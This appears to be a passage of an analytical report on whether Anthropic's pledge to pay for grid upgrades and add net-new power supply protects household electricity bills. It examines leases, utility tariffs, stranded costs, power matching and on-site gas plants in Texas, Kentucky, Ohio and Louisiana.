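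The share could be much higher or lower depending on the unknown capacity. If New Carlisle is part of Amazon's 5 GW, and the promise covers everything except Colossus and the rest of Amazon's capacity, it would cover about 11 GW, or 73%. But that assumes all the cloud capacity from Google and Microsoft counts as developed for Anthropic, which is surely too generous. About a third seems a reasonable guess for 2028, with a range from under a tenth to more than half.

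Contract values give a similar picture, though they are a poor guide to power use. Payments to a cloud company cover a mixture of chips, buildings and electricity, while payments to a landlord may cover only a building. Kahn reports at least $389.9 billion of commitments to Amazon, Google's parent company, SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in the November amendment to its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Those four companies therefore account for roughly 43% of the total. Up to 57% might be for sites developed for Anthropic, but that remainder also includes payments for chips and smaller cloud deals.

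The promise clearly covers a smaller share of Anthropic's computing today than it will in 2028. The Texas and New York sites would supply about a tenth of Parekh's 5 GW figure for 2026 if both were fully running, and Hut 8 does not expect to open its first hall in Louisiana until 2027. New Carlisle and Colossus, which the promise doesn't clearly cover, together supply more than 2 GW. For now, a household whose bill rises because of Anthropic's computing is probably more likely to live near a site the promise doesn't clearly cover.

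That should change as Anthropic moves away from the cloud companies. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totaling over 1 GW, for facilities it would run itself. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported early talks in September to rent up to another 1 GW directly from a developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo. Anthropic seems to want to depend less on its competitors, but each such lease makes it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for the site.

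Some of the 15 GW may be outside the United States. Better Data Center Project links Anthropic to renewable power in Norway and Canada, while the promise is about American ratepayers. A public list of sites would settle most of these questions if Anthropic gave each site's county, utility and power use in megawatts, named the company that signs for the electricity, and said whether the commitments apply.

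### Landlord, cloud company or tenant

The utility deals with whoever signed the agreement for electric service, and that is often not the tenant. Chris Crosby, who runs the data center developer Compass, told Clements, a former FERC commissioner who hosts the podcast *Load-Bearing*, that Compass usually acquires a site and starts work on the land and power before it has a tenant. It negotiates the electricity agreements on behalf of clients who will "eventually inherit" them. By the time a tenant arrives, the developer and the utility may already have agreed who pays for the substation.

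Anthropic promises to pay for grid upgrades through "increases to our monthly electricity charges", but if the landlord receives the utility bill, Anthropic has no such charges to increase. It has to pay the landlord and rely on the landlord to pay the utility. Anthropic can take on a landlord's grid charges this way, since it already accepts similar arrangements. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic pays the landlord's fuel costs for some dedicated power plants, without a cap, and has guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's contract to buy power.

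When a landlord develops a data center for Anthropic, Anthropic should be responsible for the effect on other people's electricity bills. The landlord builds it and lenders finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Anthropic also decides how heavily to use the computers. The landlord chose the location, which affects the cost of the grid connection, but Anthropic could have refused to rent there.

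The case for charging the tenant is weaker at Colossus. SpaceX built it for its own use and would presumably have run it without Anthropic, so Anthropic may have added little electricity demand in Memphis. On that view, Anthropic caused almost none of the local price increase and owes almost nothing.

But xAI, or some other customer that would have used the capacity, now has to find it elsewhere. If that leads someone to build another data center, Anthropic's lease has raised demand there. Rent of $15 billion a year also gives SpaceX a strong reason to build more. So the argument works fairly well for the grid connection, which SpaceX needed anyway, but much less well for the price of power across the country. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it said it would look for ways to address "our own workloads' effects on prices" even in existing buildings.

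A shared cloud campus adds a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a campus uses 500 MW, of which Anthropic uses 200 MW and other customers use 300 MW, and it raises everyone else's bills by $50 million a year. Prices rise faster as supply gets tighter, so suppose the first 200 MW would have added only $10 million and the first 300 MW only $20 million. There are at least three ways to work out what Anthropic owes:

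| Method | Anthropic | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays as if it had arrived first | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Each pays what bills would fall by if it left | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| Each pays in proportion to its power use | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |

Only the split by power use recovers exactly $50 million. Each customer would still prefer to claim it arrived first, and if all of them did, households would be left $20 million short. Only the cloud company knows how much power each customer uses, so it is best placed to collect the money and pay the utility. Anthropic could ask in its cloud contracts for a metered figure for its power use and pay its share on that basis.

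Cloud companies such as Microsoft have made their own promises, which could help households or make it unclear who covers which costs. If Microsoft pays for a substation at a campus that also runs Claude, Anthropic has nothing left to cover there, and it would be misleading for both companies to count the payment as their own. It would be worse for households if each company expected the other to cover Anthropic's share, because then neither would pay it.

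Anthropic's leases could also end before a utility recovers the cost of a power line, which may take decades. Anthropic could leave Colossus with 90 days' notice, and its deal with Nscale runs for six years. The landlord will still have the connection after Anthropic leaves, and the next tenant may have made no such promise. For costs that last longer than the lease, it is therefore safer to hold the landlord responsible, unless Anthropic agrees in the contract to keep paying after it leaves.

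## Paying for the grid connection

Anthropic promised to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades "needed to interconnect" its data centers. Interconnection is the process of connecting a data center or power plant to the grid. During that process, the utility works out what it has to build, and contracts and regulators determine how much of the cost other customers pay.

### From request to first bill

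The details vary by utility. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* describes the process for new data centers of 25 MW or more in the utility's territory in and around central Ohio. The developer must own, lease or have an option on the land. It tells the utility where the data center will be, how much power it will eventually need and how quickly its demand will grow. It also pays $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, depending on the size of the request, and loses its place in the queue if it doesn't pay within 45 days.

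The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. AEP Ohio aims to finish this study in 45 days, or 60 if the regional network needs upgrades. The study produces a plan listing the equipment the utility would have to build. If several data centers depend on the same regional upgrade, AEP Ohio puts them in one group.

In PJM, the utility also presents its design to a committee of the grid operator. The utility lists the customer's expected demand, the names of new substations and the cost of the main parts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs*. A local project does not need PJM's approval at this stage.

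AEP Ohio next gives the developer 60 days to sign two contracts. Under the construction contract, a developer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must repay everything the utility has spent. That obligation ends when the equipment is finished. The electric service contract sets the data center's capacity, its minimum bills and the number of years it must pay them. AEP Ohio then adds the data center to PJM's demand forecast, builds the equipment, switches on the power and starts sending bills.

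Between the study and the contracts, the utility has to propose who pays for each item on the list. It can charge the data center directly, or it can add the cost to the total it recovers from all its customers. For high-voltage lines, FERC approves that total and divides it among utilities when several share a line. State commissions then divide each utility's part among its customers.

How a utility divides the cost of grid upgrades greatly affects what its other customers pay. Suppose the upgrades cost $61 million a year and the data center buys 10% of the electricity the utility sells. If the utility spreads the cost evenly over its sales, the data center pays about $6 million a year and everyone else pays about $55 million.

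### Which upgrades are "needed to interconnect"

Some equipment, such as the line from the nearest substation and the transformers on the site, serves only the data center. Other upgrades strengthen the shared network, for example by putting heavier wires on an existing line. Utilities normally spread the cost of the shared network over all customers, on the theory that everyone benefits from it.

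*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes an Ohio contract, which FERC approved in December 2024, that requires a data center to pay immediately for the equipment that links it to the grid. The utility, AES, adds the cost of upgrading existing lines to the transmission rates that all customers pay. A separate state tariff should make the data center cover those upgrades eventually, and the contract requires it to pay if it never opens or uses too little power. Ohio's consumer advocate called the wording that protects other customers "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC considered that objection premature and said the advocate could raise it later.

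A utility can't safely connect a 500 MW campus if the lines behind the substation would overload, so upgrades to those lines are also "needed to interconnect." A strict reader could limit the phrase to the link between the data center and the grid, but the wider reading fits Anthropic's promise to pay the share of costs that would otherwise be passed on to consumers. The fairest test is probably whether the utility would have built the upgrade without the data center.

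Regulators already consider whether a grid project would have been needed without the data center. In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility asked to build a $23 million project for a new data center. The state commission's staff concluded that the utility would almost certainly not have needed the project yet without the data center. The utility planned to recover the money through its general transmission rates, about half of which households pay. Under this test, Anthropic would have been responsible for the whole $23 million if it had been the customer.

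The cost of regional lines is harder to assign. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, which it attributed to the retirement of power plants and to "unprecedented data center load growth", mostly in Virginia. It divided half of the cost according to each utility's share of regional demand, and the other half according to a computer simulation's estimate of how much each utility would benefit. PJM assigned about half of the total to Virginia's utilities and about 10% to Maryland's. On average, Maryland's three investor-owned utilities charge 66% of their transmission costs to households. The state's consumer advocate has since complained to FERC that Maryland households will pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years, mostly to serve data centers in other states, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026).

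Suppose Anthropic's campus is one of 20 equally large data centers that together make a regional line necessary. PJM might have built the line for the other 19 anyway, so under the test that works in Virginia, Anthropic would owe nothing. If all 20 companies used this argument, none would pay. Dividing the cost in proportion to new demand would give Anthropic a twentieth of it, which seems fairer. Anthropic has not said whether it would treat such a share as a grid upgrade cost and pay it, though its general promise to cover price increases implies that it should.

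### Paying up front or through monthly charges

Anthropic chose to pay through monthly charges. The utility first raises the money for the upgrades, and the data center repays it over many years, plus a return for the utility's lenders and shareholders.

Suppose the upgrades cost $600 million and the utility recovers the money in equal yearly payments over 20 years, with an 8% return. Each payment is $600 million × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰), or about $61 million. In the first year, $48 million of that is the return and only $13 million repays the cost of the upgrades. If the data center closes after eight years, it will have paid $489 million, but about $460 million of the $600 million will still be unpaid.

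That $460 million is a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of equipment that a utility built for a customer who leaves or uses less than planned. Unless a new customer takes over the equipment, either the utility's shareholders lose the money or its other customers pay. The sum depends on the repayment schedule. Utilities often write off an equal amount of the cost each year instead, which would make the early bills higher and leave $360 million unpaid after eight years. Equal payments over 40 years would lower the bill to $50 million a year but leave about $575 million unpaid after eight years.

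If the data center pays the $600 million up front, no debt remains for anyone else to repay. Hawesville, the Kentucky site that TeraWulf has leased to Anthropic, uses this arrangement. The site's electricity contract, which TeraWulf (2026) published in a state filing, requires a TeraWulf subsidiary to deposit the estimated cost of any new grid equipment with Big Rivers, the cooperative that supplies the power. When the work is complete, Big Rivers refunds or collects the difference between the estimate and the actual cost.

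TeraWulf signed that contract in March 2026, more than three months before it announced Anthropic's lease. Anthropic isn't a party to the contract, so any money it pays for upgrades there has to go through TeraWulf. Paying that way would still keep the promise in substance, and a deposit protects households better than 20 years of monthly payments.

Big Rivers has good reason to want the money early, because its customers are still paying off costs from the loss of aluminum smelters that used to buy much of its power. The Hawesville smelter closed in 2022, and Big Rivers has since lost about $40 million in transmission revenue there. The data center will reuse the smelter's lines, so it should need fewer upgrades than a new site would. Part of what the data center pays will go toward the smelter debts.

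Investor-owned utilities have less reason to ask for a deposit, because they earn a profit on the money they invest in the grid but not on equipment a customer pays for in advance. Monthly payments also suit a data center company that would rather spend $600 million on chips. This arrangement costs other customers nothing as long as the payments continue, but Anthropic did not say whether it would keep paying after it left a site.

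How a monthly charge is calculated also matters. Many large customers pay for transmission according to how much power they draw in the hour when regional demand is highest. Martin and Peskoe point out that a data center can lower its bill by cutting its draw or running its own generators in that hour. The lines still cost the same, so other customers pay more. Anthropic has promised to cut its power use at peak times, which would reduce what it pays for the grid under this kind of tariff. A fixed monthly charge for the upgrades would avoid this problem.

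### What large-load tariffs cover

A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms that regulators approve only for very large electricity users. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to introduce one for data centers, adopting a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025). In the order, which EPRI quotes, the commission explained that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. For instance, if demand for AI fell sharply, many data centers might close at about the same time, and the utility would struggle to find other customers to use their lines.

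AEP Ohio's final tariff sets the minimum payment at 85% of contract capacity for data centers above about 117 MW, and slightly less for some smaller ones. A data center that has contracted for 500 MW therefore pays for at least 425 MW every month, even if it uses none. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. AEP Ohio had originally asked for 90%. Data center companies had argued that serving them costs the same as serving any other large customer that runs around the clock.

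The contract lasts for a growth period of up to four years, plus eight more years. A data center can leave early only after five years at full capacity, and it must pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. It must also provide collateral worth half its minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has a high credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The table compares these terms with those of the Kentucky contract, which the parties negotiated for one site.

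| Term | AEP Ohio's data center tariff | Kentucky contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | 15 years after construction, renewed 5 years at a time |
| Minimum bill | 85% of contract capacity at the largest sites | Transmission charges and utility fees on the full 482 MW |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, with an exception for strong finances | Twice the highest monthly bill, with separate security for capacity costs |
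| Leaving or shrinking early | Exit after 5 years at full capacity, for 3 years of minimum charges | Notice of lower demand after year 6, with higher fees per kilowatt |
| New grid equipment | Customer reimburses the cost if it cancels | Customer deposits the cost in advance |

AEP Ohio's terms would cover only part of the loss in the $600 million example. A data center with a three-year growth period can leave after year eight. If its charges at full capacity bring in exactly the $61 million a year needed for the upgrades, the exit fee is 3 × 85% × $61 million, or about $156 million. That reduces the unpaid cost from $460 million to about $305 million, though lower payments during the growth period would leave somewhat more unpaid.

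The collateral in this example would be roughly $260 million. If the company went bankrupt after two years, that would cover less than half of the unpaid amount. Even a data center that honored the whole contract would pay for only 11 of the 20 years. The tariff greatly reduces the risk to other customers, but it still relies on the data center staying longer than required or on someone else needing the lines.

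That may be a reasonable bet in central Ohio, where data centers were queuing for power. The tariff also lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center if this leaves ratepayers with no stranded costs. But the new terms don't apply to data centers that were already customers or had already signed contracts, though a later rate case could change that.

A state tariff can't protect customers of other utilities. Neighboring utilities told the Ohio commission that if AEP Ohio built regional lines for data centers that never opened, PJM would charge them part of the cost. AEP Ohio's share of regional costs rises with its electricity sales, so without the data centers its share would stay low while total costs rose. Minimum bills paid to AEP Ohio would not offset that cost for households in Pennsylvania.

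### Evidence that other customers have paid

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, looked for grid projects that utilities in seven PJM states needed only to connect data centers. It identified the projects from the utilities' presentations to PJM's planning committee and used their tracking numbers to find them in PJM's regional plan. For 2024 it found 130 projects costing $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, costing almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37, costing $1.3 billion.

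The utilities described the customer as paying for only six of the 130 projects. They added the cost of the rest to the transmission rates that all their customers pay. Because other customers often share the cost of even equipment that serves a single data center, Anthropic's promise has real value in PJM even on the narrowest reading. Many of these connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*. Jacobs (2025), who wrote the study, later counted another $3 billion of such costs in 2025.

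The Kleinman Center's figure of $4.4 billion for 2022 to 2024 seems to come from this study, but the study reports $4.4 billion for 2024 alone and about $5 billion for the three years.

The $4.36 billion is the cost of building the equipment, not the increase in household bills. Recovered over 20 years at 8%, it would come to about $444 million a year. Data centers pay part of that through transmission charges, as other customers do. The average project in the study cost about $34 million, or $3.4 million a year on the same terms. The 482 MW data center in Kentucky will pay more than $10 million a year in transmission charges. If a data center in PJM pays at a similar rate, its charges could exceed the yearly cost of its own connection, and other customers might even be better off.

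The study therefore shows that all customers shared the costs, but not how much households lost overall. The first finding matters more for Anthropic's commitment on grid upgrades because the company promised to pay for them in full. If it paid only the ordinary transmission rate, other customers would still cover part of the cost of its upgrades, even though it would also help pay for their lines.

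Martin and Peskoe, at Harvard Law School, reviewed nearly 50 state regulatory proceedings about data centers' electricity prices. Forty of them concerned special contracts, which a utility negotiates with one customer instead of charging its published rates. Commissions often approved these contracts in short orders with little analysis, and few outsiders took part. If a data center pays less under such a contract than it costs to serve, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from other customers in its next rate case.

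Utilities reply that their contracts keep data centers' costs separate and do not raise other customers' bills. Martin and Peskoe consider this claim "all but impossible" to verify. Utilities ordinarily set rates by dividing costs among large groups of customers, and experts disagree about how to do even that. Calculating the cost of serving one customer on a shared network requires even more assumptions, and the utility supplies most of the data.

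Martin and Peskoe's best evidence that a utility would shift costs on purpose comes from a lawsuit against Duke Energy. Internal documents showed that Duke had offered a large customer, apparently a local utility rather than a data center, a $325 million discount and planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to others. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could overpay under a special contract, but they doubt that a utility trying to attract data centers would ask it to. Their review gives good reasons to distrust the utilities' assurances, but it doesn't measure how much cost utilities have shifted.

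Data centers can also help other customers by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, but only if the savings reach those customers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Pennsylvania utility Duquesne Light told regulators that it uses revenue from data centers to lower rates only for its class of largest customers. Households there don't benefit from that revenue, even though they help pay for the connections.

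### Confidential contracts and Anthropic's sites

Utilities often ask commissions to keep their contracts with data centers secret, and commissions usually agree. Martin and Peskoe argue that the secrecy discourages outsiders from challenging the terms, since they can't calculate what a deal would cost them. Mississippi has gone further and removed its commission's power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

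More is public in Kentucky, where only some prices are redacted from the contract for the Hawesville site. The redacted prices include the fees per kilowatt that TeraWulf will pay on top of its energy and transmission costs, but the larger fee can be estimated. TeraWulf disclosed that this fee will bring Big Rivers more than $15 million a year, which works out to at least $2.59 per kilowatt per month for 482 MW.

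The case also received more scrutiny than most of the cases Martin and Peskoe describe. The state attorney general took part, and the utilities and TeraWulf answered two rounds of written questions. The commission approved the contract on 21 August 2026 and must approve any amendment (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026). In its order, the commission found that the contract offers "adequate protections" for ratepayers, according to News From The States. Kentucky's guidelines for special contracts require the price to exceed the extra cost of serving the customer, and the commission has used these guidelines to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company.

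Entergy will initially supply 330 MW to the site Hut 8 is building for Anthropic in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. BIZ Magazine reports that the utility plans to build new transmission for it. Anthropic also has the right to make the first offer on up to 1,000 MW of further capacity there if more power becomes available, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. If Entergy builds larger lines now to allow for that growth, someone will have to pay for the unused part until the site expands.

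Entergy's agreement with Meta for a much larger data center in northern Louisiana suggests how the utility divides such costs. Entergy is building more than $3 billion of infrastructure for it, and other customers will pay $470 million, according to The Center Square. Meta pays for two 30-mile lines to its own substations. The other customers' share includes a 60-mile line between two points on Entergy's network. If Entergy divided the costs of Anthropic's site the same way, the promise would require Anthropic to also pay for any line like the 60-mile one that its data center made necessary.

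Outsiders may find that hard to check. In the Meta case, even the amount of power the data center would use is redacted in the public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*. Louisiana also had no standard tariff for very large customers as of May 2026, when a commissioner said the state was working toward one. Until it has one, the terms for each site depend largely on what the utility and the customer negotiate.

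### Records that would prove payment

Proving that Anthropic paid for the grid connection at each site, including those in Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York, requires three documents. The utility's study lists the upgrades the data center made necessary, and the utility's final accounts show what the work cost. An estimate isn't enough, because transmission projects can run over budget. The service contract shows who must pay and for how many years. If the landlord signed that contract, Anthropic would also have to publish the part of its lease that makes it responsible for the cost.

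An advance payment is fairly easy to trace. It should appear in the utility's state filings as a "customer advance" or a "contribution in aid of construction", and in PJM the presentation to the planning committee should include a statement that other customers pay nothing. In Kentucky, the relevant record is the comparison of TeraWulf's deposit with Big Rivers' actual costs.

Monthly payments need more records over a longer period. The bills should list the upgrades as a separate charge, so that ordinary transmission charges aren't mistaken for payment of the promise. Regulators also need to see whether the payments lower other customers' rates. If FERC has already allowed the utility to recover the cost of a $600 million project from all its customers, an extra $61 million a year from Anthropic helps households only if the utility subtracts it from their rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists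 found no such credit in the transmission rates for the other 124 projects in its study, though some of those data centers may have been paying under separate contracts. Anthropic could therefore pay every bill in full while households kept paying for the same substation. The utility's rate filings would show this if they listed the cost of Anthropic's upgrades and the credit for its payments separately.

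## Bringing new power plants online

A data center with a fully paid grid connection still needs electricity, and unless someone adds a power plant, it competes with other customers for the existing supply. Anthropic promised to work on adding net-new supply but did not say how to tell whether a plant qualifies, or whether its output must match the data centers' use over a year or in every hour.

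### Four tests for net-new supply

A company can buy power from a plant without adding any electricity to the grid. If Anthropic signed a contract with a nuclear plant that had been running since 1985, the plant's former customers would have to buy elsewhere, and supply would be as tight as if Anthropic had bought its power on the open market. New supply cancels a data center's effect on other customers only if it meets four conditions.

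The hardest test is whether the plant needed Anthropic's support to get built. A wind farm that had land and permits but could not get a loan until Anthropic signed a contract passes, but one that was already under construction with other buyers waiting does not. Many cases are less clear because high prices attract new plants without help from a data center company. PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in one year, so a gas plant that opens there in 2030 under a contract with Anthropic might have opened that year anyway.

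An old plant counts as net-new only if it would otherwise have shut down. The owner's threat to close it is weak evidence of this, because the owner has a strong incentive to make that threat when a data center company wants to buy the plant's power. A closure notice that the owner filed with the grid operator before talks with the company began is better evidence.

The plant also has to be in the same grid region as the data center. The Texas grid has only small links to neighboring grids, so a new plant in Ohio does almost nothing to lower electricity prices for a household in Texas. Even within one region, a plant on the far side of a congested line may lower prices there and leave them high near the data center.

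The plant has to run when power is scarce, mostly on hot summer evenings and cold winter mornings. It also has to start before the data center does. If a data center opens in 2027 and its plant in 2030, other customers face three years of a tighter power market, and opening the plant later does not compensate them for those years.

### Matching by the year and by the hour

A 1 GW data center that runs at 80% of capacity on average uses about 7 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). A solar farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum, and 25% is a reasonable figure for a sunny part of the United States. At that rate, 3.2 GW of solar produces the same amount of electricity in a year (3.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.25). A company that built this much solar could report that it matched all of the data center's electricity use, which is called annual matching.

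At noon, the solar farm might produce 3 GW, nearly four times what the data center is using. At night it produces nothing, and the data center takes all 0.8 GW from other plants. Hourly matching counts the solar farm's output only up to what the data center uses in the same hour. On a simplified day with 12 hours of sun, the solar farm covers about 45% of the data center's use.

This difference affects other customers' bills. The solar farm lowers prices around midday, when they are often already low, while the data center raises them in the evening. In PJM, the most expensive month of early 2026 was January, when days are short. PJM's capacity market credits solar with only about a tenth of its maximum output, because many of the hours with the highest risk of a power shortage are dark. The 3.2 GW solar farm would therefore offset about 0.3 GW of the data center's 1 GW in that market.

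Batteries could store the midday surplus for use at night. On the simplified day, they would have to store about 10.6 gigawatt-hours. Batteries of that size would cost roughly $2.1 billion at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, and they could not supply the data center through a cloudy week.

Hourly matching is a much better test than annual matching, but for a promise about bills it is stricter than necessary in some hours and too lenient in others. Bills don't rise much when a data center draws on spare plants at 3 a.m. in April. A plant that runs only 200 hours a year, when the grid is short of power, could do more to hold down the capacity price than a solar farm that runs every day. Anthropic's promise to "match" would help households most if the company applied it to those hours of shortage.

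### Five ways to add supply

In a long-term purchase contract, a buyer and a developer agree on a price for power from a plant that hasn't been built, say $50 per megawatt-hour for 15 years. The plant sells its power in the wholesale market. When the market price is $40, the buyer pays the developer $10 per megawatt-hour, and when it is $60, the developer pays the buyer $10. With this steady income, the developer can get a bank loan to build the plant, which lowers the market price for everyone while it runs.

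Where a monopoly utility supplies all the power, the data center usually has to pay the utility to build a plant. The plant may last 40 years but the data center's contract only 15, which creates the same stranded cost problem as a power line, though the sum is often larger.

A data center can also have its own on-site gas plant. If the site has no grid connection, the plant meets the tests of region, hours and timing, because the computers can't run without it. The developer then has to install spare generators because the grid can't provide backup. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes turbines that cracked at SpaceX's Colossus, where Anthropic rents capacity, and a Virginia data center that ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours after its on-site gas plant failed. AI computing strains this equipment because its power use can jump by megawatts within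 milliseconds. Developers increasingly add batteries to absorb the swings.

The speeds and costs in the table are rough, and a shortage of equipment or a slow permit can upset any of them.

| Option | Typical speed | Cost to the data center | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term contract for new solar or wind | 2 to 5 years, much of it waiting for a grid connection | Little up front, then steady payments | Lower prices when the plant runs, less help on winter nights |
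| Paying a utility to build a gas plant | 5 years or more | High, including the utility's profit | Reliable supply, but they may inherit the plant |
| On-site gas | 1 to 3 years once the developer has machines and permits | High, with fuel on top | Little effect on the local grid, but more competition for gas and turbines |
| Storage | 1 to 2 years, plus the grid connection | Moderate, with no fuel to buy | Relief for a few hours at the peak, slightly more total demand |
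| Keeping an old plant open | Months | Often low at first, rising as repairs mount | Avoids a loss of supply, adds nothing beyond that |

The main advantage of on-site gas power is speed, but in a tight market it need not cost much more than grid power. Anthropic's reported generator purchase works out to $2,000 per kilowatt. Spread over 20 years at 8% interest, with the generators running at 80% of capacity, that is about $29 per megawatt-hour. Fuel adds about $36 if gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the generators need 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour. The total of $65 leaves out maintenance, pipelines and spare machines. In PJM, energy and capacity together cost about $92 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026.

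### Anthropic's gas plants and power contracts

Anthropic's largest reported purchase of power equipment is a $3.4 billion deal for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. The Financial Times reported it on 8 November 2026, citing one person who knew about it, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September it took over the orders and the job of installing the generators. The newspaper could not say where Anthropic will use them.

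Neither company has confirmed the deal, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that OnePWR's financial adviser separately lists a $3.4 billion sale of the company's power-generation platform to an unnamed AI lab. Because the prices match, the report is very likely right about the deal. The adviser's notice gives no capacity, so the 1.7 GW figure still depends on one anonymous source.

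Whether these generators are net-new is debatable. OnePWR ordered them long before Anthropic made its promise, which suggests that someone would have used them anyway. But OnePWR could not pay for them, so without Anthropic the order might have been cancelled. Caterpillar would then probably have sold the machines to another data center, given how many developers want them. In that case Anthropic changed who got 1.7 GW of generators but did not add to the country's total, at least until high prices lead manufacturers to expand. For households near the data center, it matters more that the generators could supply power that Anthropic would otherwise take from the grid.

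Anthropic's October prospectus is firmer evidence of its reliance on gas, although it gives less detail about particular plants. In a risk section titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints," Anthropic discloses that some planned data centers will run on their own gas plants, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). Global Data Center Hub adds that some power and data center arrangements run for an initial 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Under these arrangements, Anthropic owes "take-or-pay" charges for computing whether or not it uses the capacity, and it also pays the landlords' fuel costs, which are uncapped.

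These terms let a developer finance a gas plant quickly. Lenders worry that the customer will leave or that fuel will become expensive, and Anthropic has taken on both risks. Its leases for Broadcom equipment last only five years, so the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. If Anthropic could no longer pay for an off-grid plant, the developer and its lenders would lose money, but ratepayers would owe nothing. This makes an off-grid plant safer for households than one that a utility builds and pays for through its rates.

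Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million for a landlord's power contract. The guarantee supports net-new supply only if the power plant needed the contract to open or stay open, and Global Data Center Hub does not report whether it did.

The 1.6 GW gas plant near Waco appears to be part of a campus that Nexus Data Centers is building in Hubbard, Texas. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed four leases there and that Google has guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan. Nexus told regulators that the plant will have no physical connection to any utility.

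Construction is well underway, but in mid-November Nexus had an air permit for only 24 engines totaling about 490 MW, less than a third of what the campus needs. It has applied for a second permit, for turbines with up to 5.2 GW of capacity. Governor Greg Abbott paused permits for data center gas plants in September, and the state resumed them in November after he lost the election. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another pause. By 20 November, data centers in Texas had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, as Thomas reported in a follow-up article, but developers had started building or running only a small part of it.

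If the second permit comes late, Anthropic will have computers it can't switch on, but other customers won't pay more for electricity unless Nexus asks for a grid connection to make up the shortfall.

The 710 MW plant near Cedar Creek is much less certain. Anthropic had no final deal there in August, when Axios reported that the plant's air permit was still pending and that nearby residents opposed the campus. That month, Anthropic, Stack Infrastructure and Nightpeak Energy agreed to follow the governor's guidelines, which require data center operators to pay for their own electric infrastructure.

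| Arrangement | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas at some planned sites, with Anthropic paying for fuel | Prospectus and its 2 November amendment | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Power and data center arrangements with initial terms of 20 years | Prospectus | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Guarantee of up to $500 million for a landlord's power contract | Prospectus | Confirmed by Anthropic |
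| 1.7 GW of generators for $3.4 billion | Financial Times, with partial support from OnePWR's adviser | Press report |
| 1.6 GW plant near Waco | Wall Street Journal for the size and leases, state permit for about 490 MW | Press report, partly supported by state records |
| 710 MW plant near Cedar Creek | Austin Business Journal, as reported by Axios | Press report of unfinished talks |

The generators, the Waco plant and the Cedar Creek plant would total about 4 GW if all three went ahead as separate projects, roughly a quarter of the 15 GW of computing Anthropic has contracted. They may overlap, because the generators could be for Cedar Creek. A different site is more likely, since the engines and turbines in Nexus's two permit applications are not made by Caterpillar. The cloud companies may also add plants for the sites they run, but no new power plant is publicly known for most of Anthropic's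 computing.

### How on-site gas can raise costs elsewhere

An off-grid gas plant protects nearby customers from both effects that Anthropic named in February, because the data center needs no new substation from the utility and buys nothing in the electricity auctions. Amazon makes this argument for a 7.65 GW gas plant it plans in Pecos County, Texas. Its spokesperson said the plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Scoop*).

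The argument doesn't account for the price of fuel. Gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity, so power becomes more expensive when gas does. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million Btu to make a megawatt-hour, so if gas rises by $1 per million Btu, the plant's power costs about $7 more per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay up to $5.60 more each month, and if it heats with gas, its heating bill would rise too.

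Anthropic's gas use alone would be too small to change the gas price much. Better Data Center Project expects about 2.5 GW of Anthropic's contracted power to come from on-site gas. Generators that need 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour and run at 80% of capacity burn about 170 million cubic feet of gas a day for each gigawatt. At that rate, 2.5 GW would take around 0.4 billion cubic feet a day, compared with US production of more than 100 billion.

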